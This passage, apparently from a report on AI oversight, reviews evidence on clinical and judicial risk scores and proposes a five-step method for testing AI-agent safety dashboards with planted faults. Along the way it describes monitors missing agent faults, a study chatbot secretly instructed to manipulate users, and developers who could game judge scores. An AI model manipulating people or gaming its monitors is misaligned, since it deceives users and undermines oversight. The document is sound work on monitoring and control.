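*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Only 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts to find one patient the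 score could have helped.

Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about how to define sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the hospital had paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses said they were getting too many.

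In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found a more basic problem when they examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which of the model's predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
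| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so a precision of 5% is about what the hospital would have achieved by flagging patients at random.

This is probably because the model's scores partly reflected doctors' own suspicions. If a doctor thinks a patient looks worse, orders a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and starts antibiotics, the score may rise because the model used antibiotics as an input. When the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis some hours later, the model will appear to have predicted it. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues examined four kinds of order, and blood cultures made the most difference.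 The AUROC was only 0.53 for predictions made before doctors ordered one. That fits this explanation, since doctors often order a culture because they already suspect sepsis.

Some of the fall occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate this effect from that of the model's reliance on clinicians, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's fall shows the effect of having less and earlier data, then that effect explains more than half of the fall for Epic's model, and reliance on clinicians explains the rest. This division is rough because the two models differ in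 other ways.

A score that reflects doctors' suspicions might be useful for counting sepsis cases afterwards, but it can't warn a doctor of something the doctor has already noticed. Watcher's scores could have the same flaw, since its second model's input includes recent human decisions. After a developer refuses several commands, the next score may rise partly because of those refusals, yet look like independent confirmation of them.

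### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

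Most alerts would still be false. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. The threshold for that share was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a score of 30 would raise an alert in only two of the four systems.

The alerts may also have inflated the model's measured accuracy. The study counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had a culture and antibiotics, and clinicians could see the alerts. If an alert led a doctor to order both for a doubtful case, the case was more likely to count as sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

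Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians during 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The new version's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With the definition the model was trained to predict, accuracy did not fall when they left out predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. However, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they left out those made after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Another measure of accuracy, which depends more on precision, rose at the same time, so the mix of patients had probably changed, which makes the fall hard to interpret.

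Even a correct prediction may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the definition of sepsis that the new version predicts.

Neither evaluation of the second version measured whether patients did better. Its score is clearly better than the first version's, but nobody has shown that displaying it improves decisions. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

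### TREWS and the alerts that doctors confirmed

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has better evidence of benefit. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined its use at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for the rest.

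In a companion paper, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) report that clinicians evaluated 89% of the system's alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Clinicians also ordered the first antibiotics nearly two hours sooner for patients whose alerts they confirmed promptly.

All the patients in the TREWS study's main comparison had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or absent ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the case is obvious or because the ward is quiet, and either could also improve the patient's chances. Adjustment removes only the differences the researchers could measure. As *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) points out, nobody randomised how clinicians responded. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the company that sells the system.

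Several differences from Epic's first model could explain the better results. At one of the hospitals, TREWS replaced a pop-up alert based on simple rules. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), twenty clinicians there described TREWS as a partner rather than a substitute for their judgement, and came to trust it through experience even without understanding machine learning. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives much of the credit to the clinicians who helped design TREWS. That is plausible, but as Mirugwe acknowledges, TREWS and Epic's model also differed in training data, what they predicted and how much support hospitals gave them.

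### Nurses who screen alerts from a distance

Kaiser Permanente, a large US healthcare provider, went further and kept the scores away from ward staff. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes its programme. Every hour, a model estimated each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. If the risk passed a threshold, a specially trained nurse in a remote office read the patient's record. The nurse then contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examined the patient and spoke to the doctor. The model produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

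Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals one after another. This let the researchers compare 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold while the programme was running with 28,462 in which a patient reached it before the programme started. After adjustment, patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days when the programme was running.

This comparison is better than the one for TREWS in that it doesn't depend on which alerts clinicians chose to answer. But Kaiser did not randomise the order in which hospitals joined, and care may have improved for other reasons. The programme also added staff, training and a standard response to each alert. Kaiser didn't test whether these additions would have saved lives with a much cruder score, or whether the ward nurses would have done just as well if they had seen the alerts themselves.

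*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a review of 11 studies in emergency care, found only three that measured effects on care or patients. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. In a larger randomised trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025), Arabi and colleagues started showing alerts to staff in 45 Saudi wards in random order, having previously generated them without displaying them. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower when staff could see the alerts, after adjustment. This is the best evidence that showing staff an alert can itself save lives, but the alerts came from a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure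 and alertness, not from AI.

### A risk score for judges

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave less encouraging results. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit another crime, and it comes with a recommendation. Researchers effectively randomised which cases included the assessment, so the judge saw it in about half.

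It is hard to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe what a person held on bail would have done if released. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare decisions despite this. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released on a promise, then caused trouble | 140 | 130 |
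| Released on a promise, no trouble | 560 | 550 |
| Required to pay cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Randomisation should give each group about the same number of people who would cause trouble if released on a promise. If ten fewer of them appear in the first row, the judge must have required bail from ten more. But the judge required bail from 20 more people in total, so the score also led the judge to require bail unnecessarily from ten people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers can't tell how many people on bail would have caused no trouble, but they can calculate how much the score changed that number, provided it affected defendants only through the judge's decision.

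In the real trial, the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions. Following its recommendations automatically would generally have been less accurate than leaving decisions to the judge. An earlier analysis of 1,891 cases from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), found that showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or the defendants' behaviour. It also found hints that showing the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

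The trial covered one county and one score, and it could have missed a small benefit. But it tested the display of a score in real cases, and its result is a reason not to assume that more information leads to better decisions.

### Colouring doubtful answers

A language model generates text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token. Software can mark the parts of an answer with the lowest probabilities. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested whether such marks lead people to check the answer.

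Researchers asked 120 people to use an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. They chose the third and last task because the tool's first answer tended to understate one car's cargo space. One group saw plain text. A second group saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw the same red numbers, but the others were left uncolored.

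| Display | Correct choice on the trap task |
|---|---:|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red and green | 58% |
| Red only | 53% |

The colours more than doubled accuracy by making people check. Among people who put the whole comparison into their first question, only 2 of 19 in the plain-text group asked a meaningful follow-up question on the trap task, the same as on the task before. With colours, the share rose from 5 of 24 on the earlier task to 15 of 31 on the trap task, so people did most of their extra checking where it was needed.

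However, each task had only two options, so guessing would have been right half the time. The colours roughly offset the harm done by the wrong answer, but many people were still misled. The researchers' setup also favoured the colours, because they gave the model correct measurements for every question except the first one on the trap task. Red therefore usually meant a real error, and asking again usually gave the right answer. Nobody tested what people do when a wrong number is shown in green. Guard models often make mistakes with high confidence, and laboratory evidence on automation bias suggests that people would check a green number less.

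### AI Watchdog

The closest study to an AI safety dashboard is *AI Watchdog* (2026), by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to manipulate them ten times, for example by flattering them or favouring one brand. In two of the five groups, a separate model read each message. When the model detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected type and asked a question to make the user think again. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, and the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups received only a briefing in advance.

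| Group (30 people each) | Followed the steered advice | Manipulative messages flagged by users |
|---|---:|---:|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's advice. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the other option. Half the people without help chose the promoted hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw this warning.

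No group became significantly better at flagging manipulation, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main outcome. Four out of five participants never flagged a manipulative message. A company that judged the warning by how many problems users reported would therefore have concluded that it didn't work.

It is less clear that people made better decisions. Except in the two choices between brands, participants only accepted or declined a suggestion, and a suggestion that follows a compliment may still be good. The published results don't show whether people given warnings also turned down more of the chatbot's honest advice. If they did, the warnings may have made them more suspicious in general, as happened when Li and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident. The choices also had no real consequences.

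A much larger share of the monitor's warnings would be false in ordinary use. In the group that could dismiss warnings, it caught about 87% of the messages scripted to be manipulative and wrongly flagged about 23% of the rest. Since 10 of the 28 messages were manipulative, about two-thirds of its warnings were right. If only 1 message in 100 were manipulative, about 4% of its warnings would be right, and users might soon ignore them.

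Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the compulsory reply to work best because it forces people to think. It did worse than the warning that required no reply, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study is a reason to try the less intrusive design first, but it doesn't prove that design is better.

### What happens on average

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did considerably better than people without it, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between options, which is what operators mostly do. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to this result.

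Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task and to worsen it when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The pattern comes from comparing different experiments, which also varied in many other ways.

The relevant comparison depends on whether people could be removed from the decision. A hospital that will keep its doctors regardless needs to know whether a score improves their decisions. A company that could let software block commands automatically also needs to know whether human review improves on the software alone. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier had missed.

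### What the successful cases have in common

The more successful systems have several features in common, but researchers have tested few of them separately.

| Condition | Evidence | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| People see a warning or doubtful-answer mark when they have to decide | Randomised comparisons found benefits for sepsis alerts, coloured answers and one form of AI Watchdog, but not for the judge's risk score | Tested, with mixed results |
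| The warning is easy to dismiss | AI Watchdog compared warnings with and without a compulsory reply | Tested, but inconclusive |
| The score adds something people don't already know | Epic's first model mostly failed to do this | Inferred |
| People can check the score quickly, and the check gives a reliable answer | Everyone in the car experiment could ask again | Inferred |
| A particular person has to respond in a set way | Kaiser's programme specified each step, but introduced them all together | Inferred |
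| There are few enough alerts to investigate | Kaiser's nurses had a manageable number, while Michigan paused Epic's alerts | Inferred |
| Users help design the system | Clinicians contributed to TREWS | Inferred |

Even together, these conditions are probably not enough. The judge in Dane County saw the score when deciding, could disregard it and was not overloaded with alerts, yet decisions did not measurably improve. The score may have added little because it summarised a record that the judge could often learn about in other ways. An operator who has already read an agent's transcript may likewise gain little from a score based on it. A score could help a great deal if the operator has thousands of unread transcripts and it reliably identifies which to read first.

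## How can a dashboard be tested before people rely on it?

Before relying on a dashboard, a company can test whether its scores pick out the right cases and whether operators act on them sensibly. AI companies have begun to test the scores. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe tests that planted faults in agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors missed. They say no company has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They work for Apollo Research, which ran the monitor tests and sells Watcher, so they have a stake in the subject. But Anthropic itself has said it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with fake dangerous prompts was close to a test of reviewers, but it tested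 hired programmers, not the staff who handle alerts.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for AI agents in drug development that treats human review as a safety control a company has to validate like any other. It rates a system's risk before considering any controls, so a company can't call a system low-risk just because somebody reviews its output. The paper applies the framework to four drug-development tasks, which shows how to plan such checks but not whether they prevent errors.

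A reasonable test of a dashboard has five steps. The procedure as a whole is a proposal, because the evidence for the steps comes from statistics, airport security and experiments in which people or AI models did other tasks.

### Step 1: Write down the decision and the claim

For each tile, the company writes down who acts on it, what they can do, how long they have and what the tile's reading means. An entry might read, "When this tile turns red, the on-call engineer pauses the agent within five minutes and reads its last 20 commands. At least one in 50 commands at this level would damage shared data." Somebody can check the one-in-50 rate, whereas "Agent risk: high" is too vague to check.

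Gaube and colleagues provide a template for this step, with questions about what signals the overseers receive, how they interpret them, how often they look, how they decide and what they can do. Completing the template for hiring software showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other.

This step has failed if two operators describe different decisions for the same tile, or if nobody can think of a result that would contradict the tile's claim.

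### Step 2: Label a local sample, including unflagged cases

A vendor's error rates describe the vendor's data, so the company has to label a sample of its own traffic. Reviewers should use a written definition of the problem and see the evidence the agent had, but not the score, which could sway them. If two reviewers label the same 100 cases and often disagree, the company should revise the definition before calculating an error rate.

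Reviewing flagged cases shows what share of alerts are correct, which is called precision. If 17 of 200 randomly chosen alerts are real, the estimated precision is 8.5%, and the true figure probably lies between 5% and 13%. That estimate is accurate enough for planning how many reviewers to hire, but it doesn't show what the monitor missed.

In the earlier example of coding agents, 98,908 commands raised no alert. Suppose reviewers read a random 1,000 of these and find nothing dangerous. The usual 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged commands that are dangerous is then about 0.3%, or roughly 300 missed commands, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). When a sample contains no harmful cases, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this limit.

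The monitor in that example caught 93 dangerous commands. If it missed between 0 and 300 others, its sensitivity is between 24% and 100%. It actually missed seven, but the company doesn't know that. To rule out seven or more misses with the same confidence, reviewers would have to read about 34,000 commands and find no dangerous ones.

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on cases that scored just below the threshold, but they have to weight each group's results by its size. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 unflagged commands scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 500 of these and find five dangerous ones, then read 500 of the other 96,000 and find none. The best estimate is 40 misses, all in the smaller group. Treating the 1,000 commands as one random sample would give an estimate of 500 misses. The larger group could contain about 570 misses, because finding none in 500 commands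 rules out only rates above about 0.6%.

The company can also plant commands it knows are dangerous and count how many the monitor flags. This measures sensitivity with far less reading, but only for the kinds of danger somebody thought to plant. Reading a random sample of unflagged cases still gives the best chance of finding a problem nobody expected.

### Step 3: Set the threshold by cost

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Intervening costs (1 − p) × C_fa on average, and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Intervening is cheaper when:

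p > C_fa ÷ (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, operators should intervene whenever the probability of harm is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. This means they should intervene in many cases that are probably harmless.

The rule holds only if intervening always prevents the harm. If it works only half the time, each miss should get a weight of 25 instead of 50, which raises the threshold to 3.8%. The threshold also depends on the action. If reading a transcript needlessly has a weight of 1 but suspending an innocent customer has a weight of 20, operators should read at 2% but suspend only at 29% (20 ÷ 70), so a single red tile can't be used for both decisions.

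The rule also works only if p is a real probability. Suppose a guard model gives 1,000 messages a score of 0.01, but 10% of them are harmful. An operator using the 2% threshold ignores them all, for a loss of 5,000 (100 misses at 50 each). Intervening on all of them would have meant a loss of only 900 (900 false alarms at 1 each). Suppose another 1,000 messages score 0.05, but only two are harmful. The operator intervenes every time, and the 998 false alarms add up to a loss of 998 to prevent a loss of 100.

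If a score isn't a probability, the company can use the labels from step 2 to find out how often there was a real problem at each score. Here is an invented example for a score from 1 to 10, with costs of 1 and 50.

| Score | Cases reviewed | Harmful | Average cost of doing nothing | Average cost of intervening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–3 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 (could be up to 0.15) | 1.00 |
| 4–5 | 400 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
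| 6 | 300 | 9 | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| 7–10 | 200 | 30 | 7.50 | 0.85 |

The threshold should be 6, but the evidence is weak. With nine harmful cases in 300, the true share could be from about 1.4% to 5.6%, and intervening is worthwhile only above 2%. The company should label more cases that scored 6 before it settles on a threshold.

Choosing the costs of misses and false alarms is also as much a policy decision as a measurement. False alarms take up the company's staff time, but a miss may harm people outside the company, so a manager under pressure to cut spending may set C_miss too low. Writing the costs down at least lets other people object to them. This step has failed if a small change in the assumed costs greatly changes the number of alerts, or if the chosen threshold produces more alerts than the staff can read.

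### Step 4: Test the operators with planted faults

Airports have long tested their staff with planted faults. Screeners at X-ray machines rarely see a real weapon, so software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags. It records whether screeners notice the images and gives them feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many to retrain and pass a test. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US clinical laboratories similarly have to process samples with known results that the laboratories aren't told.

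Planted images have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images to which software had added a weapon. The images came from a European airport where staff usually caught 88% of such weapons. After adjusting for the mix of images they had chosen, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had added the weapon to a bag. Screeners could therefore do well partly by learning to spot bad editing.

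Operators might also recognize a planted command, for instance because it doesn't fit the agent's task or writing style. Before the test, the company should mix planted and genuine commands and ask someone to pick out the planted ones. If that person can identify them without judging whether the commands are dangerous, the planted commands aren't realistic enough. The company must also prevent planted commands from running, even if an operator approves them.

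The choice of faults can greatly change the result, as two tests of AI reviewers show. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a simple AI judge caught 97% of citations that researchers had swapped for ones from a different site but only 74% of altered values. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. A test of operators should therefore include missing information, such as an agent's report that leaves out a failed test.

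The test should also include ordinary cases with no planted fault, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every fault. The full judge in *EverydayBench* caught 91% of planted faults but also flagged 12% of unmodified items. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so the systems that caught the most errors may also have raised the most false alarms. For a safety dashboard, some planted faults should have reassuring scores, so the company can see whether operators catch faults that the monitor misses.

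When testing a dashboard, measuring how active people are is a poor substitute for measuring their results. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded programmers' typing, eye movements, heart rate and breathing. None of the heart, breathing or eye-movement measures reliably separated tasks where people fixed a hidden defect from tasks where they missed it. People who fixed the defect spent more of the time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who counted clicks might reward people who missed the defect over those who fixed it.

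The test should run until the harm would have stopped. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The incident would have looked like a success if the test had measured only the time to the first human response.

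### Telling cases apart and being ready to intervene

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as signal detection, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify acting. The mathematical theory of signal detection separates how well people distinguish harmful from harmless cases (d′, or "d-prime") from how much evidence they need before they intervene (c, the criterion). Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

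d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here a hit is an intervention in a harmful case, and a false alarm is an intervention in a harmless one. The function z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell harmful cases from harmless ones. A positive c means the operator is reluctant to intervene, and a negative c means the operator intervenes readily.

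| Invented test result | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No score | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| With the new display | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.14 |
| With a display that really helps | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

With the new display, operators intervened more often, but d′ hardly changed, so they were no better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. If half the test cases were harmful, accuracy would be 70% with or without the display. Someone who looked only at hits would still approve it, because operators caught 75% of faults instead of 60%.

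Intervening more often may still be worthwhile if misses are costly enough. Among 10,000 live cases, 100 of them harmful, operators with the new display would catch 15 more harmful cases and raise 1,485 more false alarms. If each miss costs 50 and each false alarm costs 1, the change would save 750 but add 1,485 in costs. The savings would exceed the added costs if each miss cost more than 99, but the company could perhaps get the same result by telling operators to intervene more readily.

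Benk and Miller found this pattern in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. All three designs that gave a recommendation made people readier to say yes, but none significantly changed d′ or overall accuracy. A design that let people explore the evidence without giving a recommendation did not significantly change their readiness to say yes. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge didn't affect c. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift towards saying yes, which is rather broad for a study of members of the public solving a word puzzle online.

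A display can also make reviewers too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customers' reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of how another AI had supposedly verified them. As this account grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the two most advanced models barely changed. A test containing only planted errors would have missed this problem, because the models caught almost all of those errors with or without the account.

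Small tests need a correction, because d′ is infinite if an operator catches every fault. The usual correction adds half a hit and one case, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The formulas also assume that harmful and harmless cases vary equally in how suspicious they look. If that assumption is badly wrong, a change in the operator's readiness to raise an alarm can look like a change in d′, so the company should always report the hit and false-alarm rates as well.

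### Why to include a shuffled score

Comparing a real score with no score isn't enough, since people may do better simply because they think they have help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even when researchers had told them it would perform poorly.

Shuffling the scores among the test cases controls for this. Each case then shows a score that belongs to another. The screen looks the same, with as many red tiles as before, but the colours no longer carry any information about the case. Operators should see shuffled scores only in a test with prepared cases, never on live traffic.

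In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations of electricity forecasts, using AI models in place of human readers. The models judged how far off each forecast was. They were right 45% of the time without an explanation, 48% with the real one and 46% with one written for a different forecast, and these differences could easily be due to chance. When the researchers altered the data so that the forecasts became unreliable, the models detected the problem 30% of the time without an explanation but only 15% with one. The study is a good example of how to run such a test, but people may respond differently from AI models.

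Asking operators whether they like a dashboard can't replace testing their decisions. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. During practice, one group received useful explanations, another received placebo explanations with no new information, and a third received none. On a later test without explanations, the first group earned more in accuracy bonuses than either of the others, but people rated the useful and placebo explanations as equally satisfying. The same team found this in an earlier study with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025).

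With three versions of the display, the company can interpret the results roughly as follows.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| d′ is highest with the real score | The score gives operators useful information |
| d′ is equally high with the real and shuffled scores, and lower with no score | Having a score makes operators more careful, but its content doesn't help |
| d′ is the same with the real score and no score, but lower with the shuffled score | Operators follow the score, but it adds nothing to what they can already see |
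| d′ is the same with all three | Operators ignore the score or can't use it |

The company needs about 150 planted faults for each version, such as ten for each of 15 operators, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 75%. It needs more if some operators are much better than others, because one person's answers tend to be alike. Each operator should see a given case only once, and the order of the versions should vary so that practice doesn't favour one of them.

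After the test, someone should ask operators about the faults they missed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out much the same conditions for effective oversight as the European Data Protection Supervisor. These conditions can help explain each miss. An operator who never noticed a dangerous command may need a better display. One who noticed it but lacked permission to stop the agent needs that permission, and one who was too tired to concentrate needs a shorter shift.

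### Step 5: Repeat the test after changes

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, concludes that oversight can be effective only if people repeatedly test and improve it. The company should therefore decide in advance what will trigger a new test. Obvious triggers are a new version of the monitored model or the monitor, a new threshold, a new group of users and a change in who watches the dashboard.

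Stored cases and new cases reveal different problems. Suppose the company keeps 500 labelled cases and rescores them after upgrading its judge model. If 60 of them cross the threshold, the scoring has changed, since the cases are the same. But stored cases can't reveal a new kind of misuse or a change in the base rate, so reviewers also need to label new traffic regularly. If alerts suddenly fall by half, the number of alerts alone can't show whether the agents have become safer, the users have changed or the monitor has stopped working properly.

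Operators also change as they keep using a dashboard. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, but changes to the screen did not resolve their doubts about whether the work mattered. The study measured the tutors' experience, not how many errors they caught, but it is a reason to test operators again after a few months and to tell them what happened to the problems they reported.

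People may also start trying to improve the metric rather than the work it measures. If managers judge reviewers by how quickly they close alerts, reviewers may close them unread. If the measure is how many planted faults they catch, they may learn to recognise the planted ones, as Riz à Porta and colleagues fear that airport screeners do. Developers whose bonuses depend on fewer red tiles can reword the judge's instructions or train the agent until it scores well, even if it behaves no better.

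A widening gap between the metric and independent evidence is a warning sign. For example, reviewers might catch 90% of planted faults while random audits keep finding real problems that the reviewers approved, or a deception score might fall with each new version of an assistant while users complain about as many false statements as before. The company should keep some test cases secret from both developers and operators, replace them regularly, and have someone outside both teams choose the audit sample.

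### What to print on the screen

Operators rarely have time to look up a validation report, so the dashboard should show the main results at most one click from the score. An entry for the coding agents' tile might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing which commands to read first; not tested for automatic blocking |
| Last tested | 3 November 2026, with version 5 of the agent and version 2 of the monitor |
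| Tested on | Commands from the web team's agents |
| Alerts that were right | 17 of 200 checked |
| Missed cases | None found in 1,000 unflagged commands; up to 0.3% possible |
| Known weakness | Often mistakes test databases for live ones |

Each item should be specific enough to lower an operator's trust as well as raise it. A badge that says only "validated" could raise trust too much, as Steenstra and colleagues' interviews suggested, and would give operators no way to judge whether the test applies to the case they are reviewing.

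The tile also needs a "not validated" state. Software can compare the running versions with those in the last test and switch the tile to this state when they differ. The tile should then lose its red or green colour and show the reason, such as "Not validated: agent updated on 2 December". It should look different from a tile with missing data, because the operator may need to respond differently.

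Operators need to know what to do when the tile is grey. A vague warning might make them reject good advice as well as bad, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. A more useful instruction would be to approve every database command by hand until the new test is finished. The company can also test the grey state by planting faults during it.

### Cost, rare events and artificial tests

Labelling 1,000 unflagged cases at five minutes each takes 83 hours. Showing operators 150 faulty and 150 harmless cases with each of the three versions of the display takes another 75 hours at the same pace. Together, that is about a month's work for one person, not counting the time needed to prepare realistic faults. A company that runs thousands of agents can easily spare that time, but a small firm may not be able to.

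*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes the same problem for regulators. Checklists take little effort but can't show that operators catch errors. Experiments can show this, but they need specialists, and their results may not apply to another workplace. The paper suggests using a checklist first and adding an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. It also warns that, without concrete standards, companies could justify almost any form of oversight after the fact. Writing down the claim and the pass mark before the test, as in step 1, makes this harder.

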